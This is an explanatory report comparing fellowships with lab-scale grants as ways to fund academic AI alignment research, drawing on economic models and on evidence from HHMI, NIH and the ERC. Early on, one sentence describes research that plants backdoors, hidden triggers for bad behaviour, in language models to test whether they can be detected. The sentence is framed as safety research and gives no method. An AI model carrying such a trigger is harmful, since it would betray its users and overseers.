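# Individual fellowships and lab-scale grants in academic AI alignment research

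## Two ways of paying academics to study AI alignment

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend and stay under human oversight. AI companies do much of it, and universities do a good deal as well, with funding from foundations, governments and some of the same companies. A funder who wants academics to take up the subject has two main options. It can support one person, often a doctoral student or a recent PhD, for several years with few instructions. Or it can give a larger sum to an institute or research group to hire staff and buy computing power. It is not known whether the two lead to different research, and nobody has yet tested this by randomly assigning alignment researchers to one or the other.

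### Theory work and empirical work

Theory work is research whose main product is a definition, a proof, a model or an argument. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, describes one example in its grant announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working with colleagues to apply mechanism design to AI systems. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with which rules will lead self-interested participants to behave as the rule-maker wants. The team models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. It also studies "memory design". A developer can build a system to remember or to forget, which lets the developer shape its behaviour in a way no employer can with a human employee.

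Empirical work mainly produces measurements of AI systems or experiments on them. *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research from the large American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lists a typical example among its favourite topics. Researchers plant a backdoor in a language model, a hidden trigger that causes bad behaviour when it appears in the input, and then test whether standard alignment techniques detect or remove it. This experiment requires a model the researchers can retrain and the processors to retrain it on, whereas the economists can do most of their work with time and mathematics.

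Many projects combine theory and empirical work. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who hold a grant from the same round as the economists, work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. Their alternative, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, follows a known probability distribution, so in principle a developer could anticipate the outcome and steer it. That work is theoretical, but the grant pays for testing the method at a meaningful scale, so a count that divides projects into theory and empirical work has to choose one category for a project that involves both.

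### How university research gets its money

The university employs the professor, who raises outside money to pay much of the rest of the research group. Funders support junior researchers in two ways, which GAO's *STEM* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, calls direct and indirect. With direct support, an agency awards a fellowship and sets the pay. With indirect support, it gives a grant to a university, which sets the pay of the people it hires.

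In computer science the indirect route dominates. Among people who received US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, 57.7% named a research assistantship, traineeship or similar post as their main support and 14.9% a fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*. Postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after the PhD, depend on grants even more. In 2023, research grants were the main support for 68.2% of computer science postdocs and fellowships for 8.3%, according to the centre's *Primary mechanism of support for postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health*. In mathematics, by contrast, 63.1% of new PhDs had supported themselves mainly by teaching and only 15.8% by research assistantships. The type of funding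 therefore already varies with the type of research before alignment funders spend anything. A mathematician who comes to alignment theory may have had little to do with research grants, while a computer scientist has probably worked on someone else's grant.

A grant also determines who controls the work. Under *Award Administration*, a chapter of the US National Science Foundation's handbook, the university has full responsibility for the project and its results. The lead researcher may pursue interesting leads and switch to a more promising method, as long as the foundation is told of any significant change. Changing the objectives or scope requires the foundation's prior approval. A lead researcher who wants to cut the time promised to the project by a quarter or more must also go through the university. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the original university can nominate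 a replacement and keep the award. The award can move with the researcher only if both universities and the foundation agree.

Teams can make quite detailed promises at the outset. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* covers the round that funded the economists and the Stanford pair. Applicants first submitted up to 500 words on the problem, up to 500 on deliverables and their timeline, and up to 200 on the budget. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks developing this into a full proposal with an adviser from the funder's side. The institute pays winners monthly in arrears, on condition that they report against milestones, and at the end its staff check whether the team has met "all agreed outcomes". A proof that cannot be completed or an experiment with unexpected results fits awkwardly into such a schedule, though the institute can adjust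 the frequency of reporting to suit the project.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research and gave the field about $10 million in 2025, according to the same digest. These figures are the compiler's best guesses, and Coefficient Giving's total covers far more than universities.

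The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, has run fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs since 2021. It took no applications in autumn 2026. According to its *Fellowships* page, which gives no return date, the programme is paused while it is reassessed. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a coalition that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. *The Alignment Project*, published by the same institute, now lists the scheme as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026.

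AI companies mostly fund academic alignment research through joint schemes. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, which Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back. According to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm joined Schmidt Sciences and others in a 2026 call for proposals on the risks of many AI agents interacting, with awards capped at either $300,000 or $1 million.

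### Fellowships, project grants and lab-scale grants

A fellowship is an award to a named person, usually for two to five years, that leaves the choice of project largely to that person. For example, Open Philanthropy set aside about $1.84 million over five years for eleven doctoral students in machine learning and gave them "a broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2022). One of them used tools from physics to build theoretical models of neural network training. Another had helped develop a standard benchmark of how well models withstand adversarial inputs.

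The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* pay five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing. Its postdoctoral fellowship has the same research fund and an $80,000 stipend. (Many organisations also call a mentored placement of a few months a fellowship. Such short fellowships are a form of training, and they are not multi-year academic awards.)

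A project grant funds work that the applicant has described in a proposal. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy expected a single project to run for six months to two years. After renaming itself Coefficient Giving, it gave Pascal Poupart of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer, as the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists smaller awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, made through its Challenge Fund.

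A lab-scale grant goes to an institute or research group and is large enough to pay for several staff, substantial compute (the computing power or paid model access that experiments need), or both. In the upper tier of its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered $1 million to $5 million or more for one to three years, and preferred joint proposals from several labs. Winners could ask for money to buy compute or for time on the foundation's own machines, and the foundation also offered software engineers and credits for commercial models. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the foundation pays large projects in one-year instalments, and each later year's funding depends on progress towards the goals in the proposal. It makes exceptions where a university needs several years' money in hand to hire a postdoc.

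| | Fellowship | Project grant | Lab-scale grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A named person, usually a student or postdoc | A university or nonprofit, for a lead researcher's project | An institute or research group, sometimes several labs |
| Length | Two to five years | Six months to three years | Often one to three years |
| Typical size | Stipend of $40,000 to $80,000 a year, plus tuition for students | About $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $5 million or more |
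| Freedom to change direction | Wide | Methods can change; new objectives usually need the funder's consent | Tied to the proposal, or wide if the grant is general support |
| Compute | A small allowance, often shared with travel | A budget line or cloud credits | A large budget line, sometimes the funder's own machines |
| Renewal | Fixed term, sometimes with an extension | New application | Yearly review, or new application |

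Real awards do not always fit these columns. The AI2050 early-career fellowship goes to a named person but funds a particular two-year project, with up to $300,000 (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). In the latest round, 28 early-career and senior fellows share $18 million over three years, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship to ensure AI benefits society*. That averages over $640,000 each, more than many project grants. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered start-up money to new professors, which supports a whole lab on the strength of one person. It also offered general support to research institutes outside universities, which lets the institute's leaders choose the work. Large grants can also be divided into small ones. The research institute FAR.AI, for example, funds academics and independent researchers out of $12 million from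 Open Philanthropy (FAR.AI, *Grantmaking*).

### Three outcomes to compare

The first outcome is the balance of theory and experiment in what researchers produce. The second is independence, meaning the freedom to choose questions and publish results without pressure from a funder, an employer or an AI company. A fellow whose funder sets a broad mandate may still need a supervisor's approval, and a professor whose large grant frees them from relying on the university's budget may still be bound to the funder's agenda. Some conditions apply after the award ends. Future of Life Institute fellows agree to give half their pay to charity if they join one of several leading AI companies within two years of finishing.

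The third is access to compute. Unlike the other two, it is partly a term of the award itself, since a grant may include time on a cluster. The open questions are how much compute researchers can actually use, because a fellow may work in a well-equipped lab, and whether having more changes what they study. If it does, compute is one of the causes of the balance between theory and experiment, and comparing fellows and labs with equal compute removes part of the difference being measured.

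### Why a simple comparison misleads

Differences between the papers of fellowship holders and those of large funded labs may partly reflect how funders chose the two groups. Open Philanthropy picked its 2022 fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in the long-term effects of AI. The Alignment Project judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Schmidt Sciences listed fit with its own research agenda first, and warned applicants against vague methods such as "we will explore". Someone with a half-formed idea might do well in Open Philanthropy's competition and badly in Schmidt Sciences', regardless of what the money would have done for the idea.

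A selection effect is a difference that arises because a funder picked different people. In an invented example, 60% of fellows' papers are theory, compared with 30% of papers from large funded labs, and the same fellows would have written 50% theory under lab-scale grants. The type of award then accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap, and the choice of people accounts for the other 20. In practice, nobody can observe the 50% figure, because the fellows did not work under lab-scale grants.

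Random assignment would deal with this, since the two groups would be alike on average before the money arrived. Without it, researchers can compare winners with applicants who narrowly lost. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 of more than 800 proposals and funded 60, so it turned down about 40 strong ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, chose 14 doctoral fellows from 240 applications, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Comparisons within either pool could show what that award does for people who wanted it, but not how they would have fared with the other kind of award.

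Even without the selection effect, the 10 points in the invented example could have several causes. A five-year fellowship and a three-year, $5 million grant differ in amount, length and conditions. If fellows write more theory, it may be because they are free to, because they have time for slow problems, or because $10,000 does not buy many experiments. A funder would want to know which, because in the last case it could keep the fellowship and add compute.

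Open Philanthropy's 2022 class cost it about $167,000 per fellow. Adjusting for the five fellows whose costs it split with the Future of Life Institute, a full award cost closer to $216,000. At those prices, $5 million pays for between 23 and 30 doctoral students. It is therefore more useful for a funder to compare one lab with that many fellows, who may each pursue a different research direction, than with a single fellow.

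The two groups are also connected. Daniel Kunin, the fellow who modelled neural network training with tools from physics, was a student of Surya Ganguli, who now shares the Alignment Project grant for testing a new optimiser. A paper by such a student could count as the product of the fellowship, of the supervisor's grants, or of a lab already doing this sort of work.

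## What economic models of research funding predict

Economic models can isolate some of the differences between a fellowship and a lab-scale grant, such as who decides what to study next and what happens to a researcher whose project fails. The main models are not about AI alignment and do not directly compare these two kinds of award, so applying them here takes some interpretation.

### Failure and the choice of a new topic

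*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) examines how to pay people so that they explore, which means trying an untested line of research instead of extending one that already works. The paper is mainly about company managers, but it also gives academic tenure as an example, because researchers who know they will keep their jobs are more willing to try directions that will probably fail.

In the model, a person works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The conventional method succeeds with a known probability p. Nobody knows how often the new method succeeds. The initial estimate, q, is lower than p, but a single success would raise it to u, which is higher than p. The person can use the conventional method twice, or can explore, which means trying the new method first, keeping it if it succeeds and otherwise going back. Exploring produces more successes on average when

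q > p / (1 + u − p)

Suppose the existing method has a 0.5 chance of success (p), and a new method would have a 0.8 chance in the second period if it succeeded in the first (u). The new method is then worth trying first if its initial chance of success (q) is above about 0.385. A method that looks worse than the existing one can therefore be worth trying, because the result helps the researcher choose between them in the second period.

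Whether a researcher will try a new topic depends on what happens to their funding if it fails. In an invented example with two periods, a safe topic yields 1 unit of useful research per period. A new topic has a 0.2 chance of yielding 4 units in each period. If it fails, it yields nothing in the first period, and a researcher who still has funding returns to the safe topic for the second.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected output |
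|---|---|---|
| Stay with the safe topic | 1 + 1 | 2.0 |
| Explore, keeping the funding after a failure | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 | 2.4 |
| Explore, losing the funding after a failure | 0.2 × 8 | 1.6 |

A researcher who wants to produce as much as possible will explore a new topic if the chance of keeping the funding after a failure is above 50%, and will otherwise play safe. A new topic is worth trying if its chance of working is above about 14% with secure funding, or above 25% with insecure funding, so the funding terms make no difference to very promising or very unpromising topics.

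A longer award encourages exploration only if the funding continues after a failure. Over five periods, playing safe yields 5, while exploring yields 7.2 if the funding continues and 4 if it stops at the first failure. Schmidt Sciences, for example, pays in yearly instalments. If its staff count a well-run experiment with a negative result as progress, researchers can treat the later years as fairly secure. Otherwise, a three-year award may encourage exploration only slightly more than a one-year award.

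A funder may not notice this problem, because it loses less from a failure than the researcher does. If the funder gives the failed explorer's second-period money to somebody with a safe topic, its expected output is still 2.4, while the researcher's is 1.6.

Manso then adds a funder who can see results but not which method produced them. To encourage exploration, this funder should pay nothing extra for early success, since that is more likely with the conventional method. It should reward people who succeed twice, or who fail and then recover. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best contract may even include a payment for early failure. A series of short contracts cannot replace this contract, because paying for early success pushes people towards the conventional method and paying for early failure tempts them to do nothing.

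Job security also has a drawback in the model, because the threat of losing funding discourages slacking as well as exploration. Manso finds that this threat helps when people are mainly tempted to slack and does harm when they are mainly tempted to play safe. The case for tolerant fellowships therefore assumes that funders have chosen people who will work hard without the threat.

Tolerating early failure may not be enough to encourage innovation without a reward for later success. In a laboratory experiment described in Manso's *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. They could fine-tune the previous manager's choices or try something different, such as a new location. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of all profits, and some a share of profits from the second half only. Ederer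 and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation* reports that the third scheme led to more innovation and better performance than either of the others. A fellowship stipend is a fixed wage, and the reward for late success usually comes from elsewhere, such as universities' hiring decisions.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, in *NIH Peer Review*, apply the same reasoning to biomedical grants. They recount how Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980 with three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, but he put almost all his effort into it. He later called this "a big gamble", since his funding would have ended if he had failed to get good data in time. He got the data within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. A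 project grant can therefore leave room for exploration, but only for a scientist willing to risk the next grant. This is a single success, however, and scientists whose similar gambles failed rarely describe them.

NIH's Pioneer Awards run for five years and favour bold ideas, but Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, expect holders to still fear failure because they must compete for ordinary grants afterwards. The same would apply to a fixed-term alignment fellowship. The paper compares NIH grantees with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that instead gives researchers two more years of money after dropping them, while they look for other support.

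### The funder's option to stop

A promise to tolerate failure can make a funder more cautious about whom it supports. *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) models a project that needs money in two stages, where the first stage reveals how good the project is. An investor who has promised to continue after a bad first stage must make both payments, while one who is free to stop risks only the first.

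Suppose the researcher in the earlier example has no safe topic to return to, and each period of funding costs the equivalent of 1 unit of research. A funder committed to both periods should turn the project down, because it would spend 2 for an expected output of 1.6. If the funder can stop after a failure, it should accept, because it spends only 1.2 on average for the same output. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf find that the option to stop is more valuable when the first stage reveals more. Investors who commit to tolerating failure therefore encourage people to propose risky projects but become less willing to fund the riskiest ones.

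They make a similar point about hiring. A company board that gives its chief executive a long, secure contract will tend to choose someone experienced, while a board that can easily dismiss the chief executive may take a chance on someone younger. A funder offering an alignment researcher five years of secure support has the same reason to prefer a strong track record. If so, fellowships could make each holder more adventurous and still go to people with fairly conventional ideas.

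Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf treat universities and government laboratories as partial exceptions because these institutions do not need each investment to pay for itself. The same is true of philanthropic funders up to a point, but their budgets are limited, and money committed to a failed project cannot fund another.

### Control over the research direction

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models scientists who can follow either a practical strategy, which may advance the current project, or an alternative that interests them more. A university lets them choose, while a company can require the practical strategy but has to pay them more for giving up the choice. The paper cites a study of biology PhDs with several job offers, in which this pay difference was roughly 20–30%.

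Let V be the value of success at the last stage of a project, p the chance of success if a scientist follows the practical strategy, and z the extra pay a scientist would need to do the less appealing work. Control is worth paying for when pV is greater than z. Success at earlier stages is worth less because later stages may fail. In one illustration, a drug worth $10 billion needs ten successful stages. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the last nine will all succeed, completing the first is worth about $10 million. In the model, freedom is therefore better early on and control is better nearer the end.

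Freedom has another advantage if the alternative strategy sometimes starts a new line of research. A company may ignore that line because it is too far from a product to justify company wages, but some university scientists will pursue it. This part of the model is the most relevant to alignment because researchers there disagree about which approaches will matter.

A lab-scale grant does not fit neatly into either category. The professor who wins it may have considerable freedom, but the grant's postdocs and engineers work on the professor's project. Under the model, 25 fellows with different interests would likely cover more topics than a single lab at the same cost.

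Fellows' preferences may not differ much. Aghion and colleagues assume that all scientists at a given stage like the same kind of work. Under that assumption, if there are 24 fellows and a 50% chance that the practical strategy is the appealing one, either all 24 work on it or none do. If their preferences were independent, about 12 would. Fellows who have read the same papers and hope to impress the same employers could easily share the same preferences, and a funder who wanted variety would then have to select for it.

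Funders can also control research through equipment. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a company that buys laboratory equipment suited to only one kind of experiment, so it does not need to tell researchers which kind to run. Compute could have a similar effect. A professor with a large cluster and engineers to run it has good reason to choose projects that use them, even if the funder has not asked for empirical work.

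### Why hidden effort discourages risk

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) explains why scientists might avoid risk even though science as a whole would benefit from more of it. Other scientists decide who gets jobs and prizes, and they mostly see publications, so they cannot tell whether somebody with no results took a worthwhile risk or did very little. They reward publications to encourage hard work, but this also penalises people whose ambitious projects fail.

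*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* gives a numerical example in which r is the chance that a project produces nothing publishable even with full effort. Riskier projects produce better results when they work, so the average value of a publishable result is also r. With effort e between 0 and 1, expected productivity is e × r × (1 − r), which is highest, at 0.25, when e is 1 and r is 0.5. The reward system that scientists would choose gives about 0.203, or 19% less. Scientists accept the loss because a system with large prizes for major discoveries would leave too many of them with little to show for their work.

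If everybody could see how much effort scientists put in, the problem would disappear, because the scientific community could pay them the same for doing the agreed work, whatever the result. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, scientists who billed their hours like lawyers might have more job security and take more risks, but most would object to the monitoring.

A lab director can see who is working more easily than the wider field can, so a lab with several years of funding could protect a postdoc whose experiment fails. Gross and Bergstrom doubt that supervisors offer much of this protection, because academic supervisors mainly reward people according to how the wider field regards their work. They also limit their model to individuals and small teams, because the need to coordinate very large projects, such as particle physics experiments, makes effort visible to outsiders. An alignment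 lab with ten staff and a shared cluster is probably closer to the small teams.

A fellowship protects income during its term, but the holder still needs publications afterwards. This may be particularly hard for theorists, because two years on a failed proof may leave very little to publish, while an alignment experiment that finds no effect can sometimes become a paper. Some journals now accept a study based on its design, before the results are known, which protects researchers against negative findings. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that such schemes suit surveys, trials and replications better than mathematical work.

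### The compute threshold

All these models concern choices between projects that the researcher could actually carry out. Compute can rule a project out altogether. Suppose an experiment costs $500,000 and the fellowship's whole research budget is $300,000. The fellow is free to choose the experiment but cannot run it. A longer term does not help, and neither does tolerance of failure. (The $300,000 is generous: it is 30 times the research fund of a Future of Life Institute fellow.)

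A fellow who can't afford enough compute might turn to theory, use a smaller model or borrow compute from a supervisor. If many fellows turn to theory for this reason, giving each an extra $200,000 for compute would change what they publish, but giving them more freedom would not.

The argument works only for costs between the two budgets. If the experiment costs $250,000, the fellow and the lab can both pay for it, and if it costs $50 million, neither can. The argument also assumes that the experiment can't be divided. A $50,000 pilot might show whether the full version is worth running, and two fellows with $300,000 each could pool their budgets if their funders allowed it.

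Splitting the work into stages requires a funder who is ready to pay for the next one. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes how investors learn about a new venture through a sequence of investments. In the model in *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014), investors who expect money to be scarce later move towards less innovative companies. With the Alignment Project closed to applications and the Future of Life Institute's fellowships paused, a researcher might reasonably hesitate to start an experiment that needs a second large grant, though this is less of a concern for a theorist who mainly needs a salary.

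### Predictions for alignment, and what the models leave out

The models' clearest prediction is that a long fellowship should lead to more untested theory than a series of short project grants, provided that its holder can fail early and still have time to try something else. A lab-scale grant should lead to more exploration than a fellowship when the experiments are too expensive for a fellow, even if the grant's conditions are somewhat stricter. The models also predict that fellows will choose a wider range of topics than a lab's junior staff. They predict little about independence from AI companies, since they do not include a researcher who hopes to work for one later.

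Manso models innovation as one person's decision, but notes that teams often produce it and that exploration can be worth more in a team, because everyone can use what one member discovers. It therefore does not follow that individuals explore more than labs. Suppose one member of a five-person lab tries the new topic from the earlier example. If it works, all five switch to it in the second period. The lab's expected output rises by 2.8, from 10 to 12.8, compared with a gain of 0.4 for a researcher working alone. Fellows who publish quickly could give one another much the same benefit, although a lab can also share unfinished code and failed attempts.

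Labs can spread risk as well. If a lab runs five independent projects, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. James Evans, who studies how scientists choose topics, told Inside Science that funding by project makes this almost impossible. He suggested funding investigators instead, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, but also spoke well of Bell Labs, the former telephone company laboratory, which funded groups. The important distinction for Evans is therefore between funding projects and letting researchers choose among them.

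A group that has room to fail may not use it. Manso describes how Bank of America set up a central fund to test new services in 25 branches, with a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year only 10% of the tests failed. The team's leader explained that too many failures would have made it hard to win acceptance in the rest of the bank. A lab that depends on the goodwill of a funder or university may behave the same way.

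The economic models also leave out shared staff. An engineer who maintains the code for training and testing AI models can support several projects, including ones too small to justify hiring their own engineer. A fellow usually cannot hire anyone. For empirical work, access to such staff could matter as much as compute, and it would make labs look more productive than fellows for reasons unrelated to freedom or tolerance of failure.

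The models mostly leave out funders that know more than the researcher about which topics are promising. Manso does consider a funder that is better at judging results, and concludes that it must share its assessment promptly so the researcher knows whether to continue. But if a researcher believes a new topic has a 20% chance of working and the funder correctly believes it has 5%, exploring it has an expected output of 1.35, even with secure funding, compared with 2 for the safe topic. A funder that knows of a neglected topic with a 30% chance could raise expected output to 3.1 by asking for work on it. Alignment funders with specialist staff may sometimes be in this position, which is an argument for publishing lists of preferred topics.

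More often, the researcher knows more than the funder about how the work is going. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies a researcher who may privately obtain a promising early result. If the funder lowers the bonus for success after hearing good news, the researcher has a reason to hide it. The best contract sets the bonus schedule in advance and does not change it in response to reports. Li compares this with NIH grants, where annual reports help decide whether funding continues but the yearly amounts are generally fixed at the start. The model assumes that both sides can recognise success and write it into a contract, such as showing that a drug works. In alignment, a funder can check a proof or a benchmark score, but a contract that pays when a method has made AI systems safer would be much harder to write.

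## Comparisons of long personal awards with project grants

Economists have compared long personal awards with project grants in biology and other sciences, though not in AI alignment. The best-known comparison concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which supports biologists for long periods and lets them choose their projects. Azoulay and colleagues found that scientists who joined HHMI published highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similar scientists with NIH project grants. HHMI's skill at choosing people probably explains part of that gap. Results from studies in Europe and Japan are more mixed.

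### The HHMI study

In the 1990s, HHMI appointed investigators for five years at a time and usually renewed them. Investigators considered the first review lenient and thought reviewers cared more about whether they had started risky new projects than about what they had achieved. The second review depended much more on performance, and anyone HHMI dropped kept some funding for two more years. The standard NIH project grant, the R01, ran for three to five years and had specific aims, and its funding stopped at once if NIH did not renew it. Manso's model therefore predicts more exploration at HHMI.

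Azoulay and colleagues began with 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and a comparison group of 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. The comparison group had to be unusually strong because HHMI looks for scientists who already have a big success. Prize panels choose people in much the same way as HHMI, but earlier in their careers, and often with similar judges.

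The economists then estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their career age, NIH funding, number of high-impact papers as last author (the usual place for the head of a biology lab) and a few other factors. They trimmed the groups to 69 investigators and 348 controls by dropping people with no close counterpart in the other group, and gave more weight to the controls who most resembled HHMI investigators. Under the usual weighting formula, a control with an estimated 50% chance of appointment counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance.

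Finally, they compared how much each group changed. In a hypothetical example, investigators go from 2 highly cited papers a year to 4, while the weighted controls go from 1 to 1.5. The investigators end up with 167% more than the controls, but they started with 100% more. Their output doubles while the controls' output grows by half, so the estimated effect of the appointment is an increase of only 33% (2/1.5 ≈ 1.33).

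On this basis, an HHMI appointment led a scientist to publish 39% more papers overall and about 97% more papers in the top 1% by citations. It also led to 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less, after adjusting for age, than the scientist's least-cited work from before the appointment. The keywords of the investigators' new papers overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier papers, which suggests they had moved to new topics.

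Azoulay and colleagues regard the flops as good evidence of risk-taking, because a programme that merely picked talented people should not produce more failures. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because flops rose by about the same proportion as papers overall. A scientist who simply published more papers of the same kind would have had almost as many. The increase in papers in the top 1% is harder to explain this way, since it was much larger than the increase in total output.

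### Did HHMI improve its investigators or find them?

Nintil, a blog about how science works, critiqued the study in detail and found the 97% figure implausibly large. Before their appointments, the HHMI investigators already had 2.28 times as many top 1% papers as the controls, on average, and by the end of the study their career totals were 2.65 times as high. The most successful investigator had 144 such papers and the most successful control had 38, although the control group was more than five times as large. Weighting can make two groups look alike on average, but the controls may have included nobody comparable to HHMI's best scientists.

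HHMI also knew more about the candidates than the economists did, because it interviewed them. The economists had publication counts, funding totals and some personal details, and their statistical model explained only 16% of the variation in who got an appointment. If HHMI's judges could tell from an interview that somebody was about to do something important, the estimated effect of the appointment would include success that would have happened without it.

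Some scientists with strong publication records are skilled and others were lucky, and their records can look the same. The lucky ones' later output tends to fall back towards the average. If HHMI could recognise skill and the control group included more lucky scientists, the gap between the groups would widen even if the HHMI appointment had no effect. Nintil suspects that something like this happened, because the controls' output of highly cited papers fell after the comparison began.

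Azoulay and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that HHMI's scientists were more adventurous to begin with. But the two groups had worked on similarly novel topics before the appointments, and scientists could not apply to HHMI themselves. Each university could nominate only a few, which made it harder for adventurous people to select themselves. Nintil replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and could nominate adventurous people accordingly.

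A simpler before-and-after estimate is less sensitive to existing trends and gives a 43% increase in top 1% papers instead of 97%. The 43% figure is safer to use and still large, though it probably also includes some selection. The evidence that HHMI investigators took up new topics is also modest. By one measure of novelty, the age of a paper's keywords, their advantage was about 0.027 years, or ten days.

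The gap is also smaller with a different comparison group. According to MIT News, HHMI investigators had about three times as many top 1% papers as the prize-winning controls before any adjustment, but only 50% more than 92 holders of MERIT awards, which NIH gives to especially promising projects. The HHMI and MERIT groups had about the same number of top 5% papers. Azoulay called the study "the first word on the topic, not the last" and said it did not mean NIH should become HHMI.

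Selection may also have worked through junior staff. On average, each HHMI investigator trained 1.13 later winners of early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for the controls. Azoulay and colleagues think students and postdocs with a taste for exploration probably sought out HHMI labs. If so, HHMI changed what those labs studied partly by changing who wanted to work there. A fellowship for a single doctoral student could not have this effect.

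### Cost and scale

HHMI support is roughly $1 million a year per investigator, so some of the increase in output that seems to come from freedom could come from the extra money. The investigators also kept winning NIH grants, so the study does not cleanly separate people on personal awards from people on project grants.

NIH's five-year Pioneer Award is similar. It gives a scientist about $700,000 a year based on a CV and a short research plan. Nintil summarises an official evaluation of the 35 people who won it between 2004 and 2006. The evaluators compared them with unsuccessful finalists, HHMI investigators, R01 holders with similar records and randomly chosen R01 holders. They also had 94 experts rate 1,923 papers for impact and innovation, so that the comparison didn't rely entirely on citations.

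The experts rated the Pioneers' papers much higher than those of R01 holders with similar records. The 25th percentile of the Pioneers' scores was about equal to the 75th percentile of the R01 holders' scores. HHMI investigators scored slightly higher than the Pioneers. The finalists should have been the best comparison, but they had somewhat weaker records than the winners before the competition, so differences between the two groups may reflect selection rather than the award.

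For the same money, NIH could have funded a random set of R01s that produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more citations in total. The Pioneers did better only among the most highly cited papers. A funder that wants steady progress across many questions would choose the R01s. A funder that expects a few exceptional results to matter far more than the rest might choose the Pioneers, although the evaluation does not report the number of most highly cited papers per dollar.

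In an earlier report on the Pioneers, 7 of 21 winners had changed their planned research and 6 thought their project had failed, so the award seems to have left room for changes of plan and for failure. But of the applicants who did not win, 80% still did at least part of the research they had proposed, and 24% did all of it, with other grants or no funding. The award's effect on what scientists study is therefore smaller than the winners' papers alone suggest.

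Azoulay himself has doubts about whether HHMI's approach would work for a much larger group, since HHMI funds only about 250 people. The best evidence on this comes from the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, or MIRA, run by the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, the part of NIH that funds basic biomedical research. MIRA generally lasts five years and supports a lab's whole research programme instead of a specific project. The Department of Health and Human Services says in a funding notice that MIRA, unlike similar awards at other NIH institutes, is not limited to a small number of investigators. By 2025 it supported over 70% of the institute's scientists with R01-type funding, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies.

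The institute renewed 86% of the first MIRA grants when they came up for renewal in 2021, compared with 45.3% of R01s. FASEB reports that the rates were 72% and 33% for scientists who had won their first grant early in their careers. In the invented example in the previous section, a researcher explored a new topic only if the chance of keeping the funding after a failure was above 50%. The MIRA figures show that a large public funder can offer this kind of security to ordinary grantees, although they don't measure the chance of renewal after a failure.

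According to FASEB, an initial comparison found that established MIRA holders published more papers a year than similar scientists with R01s, and that MIRA holders applied for fewer grants from other parts of NIH. Spending less time on applications may explain the extra papers. Neither result shows whether the scientists chose different questions, which an alignment funder would most like to know.

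### The European Research Council

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support high-risk, high-gain research. Its grants average about €2 million over five years and go to a named scientist, who proposes the topic and hires a team, so they are personal awards large enough to run a small lab. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, examined 10,036 applications from the ERC's first seven years to test whether it selected risk-taking scientists and whether its funding led them to take more risks.

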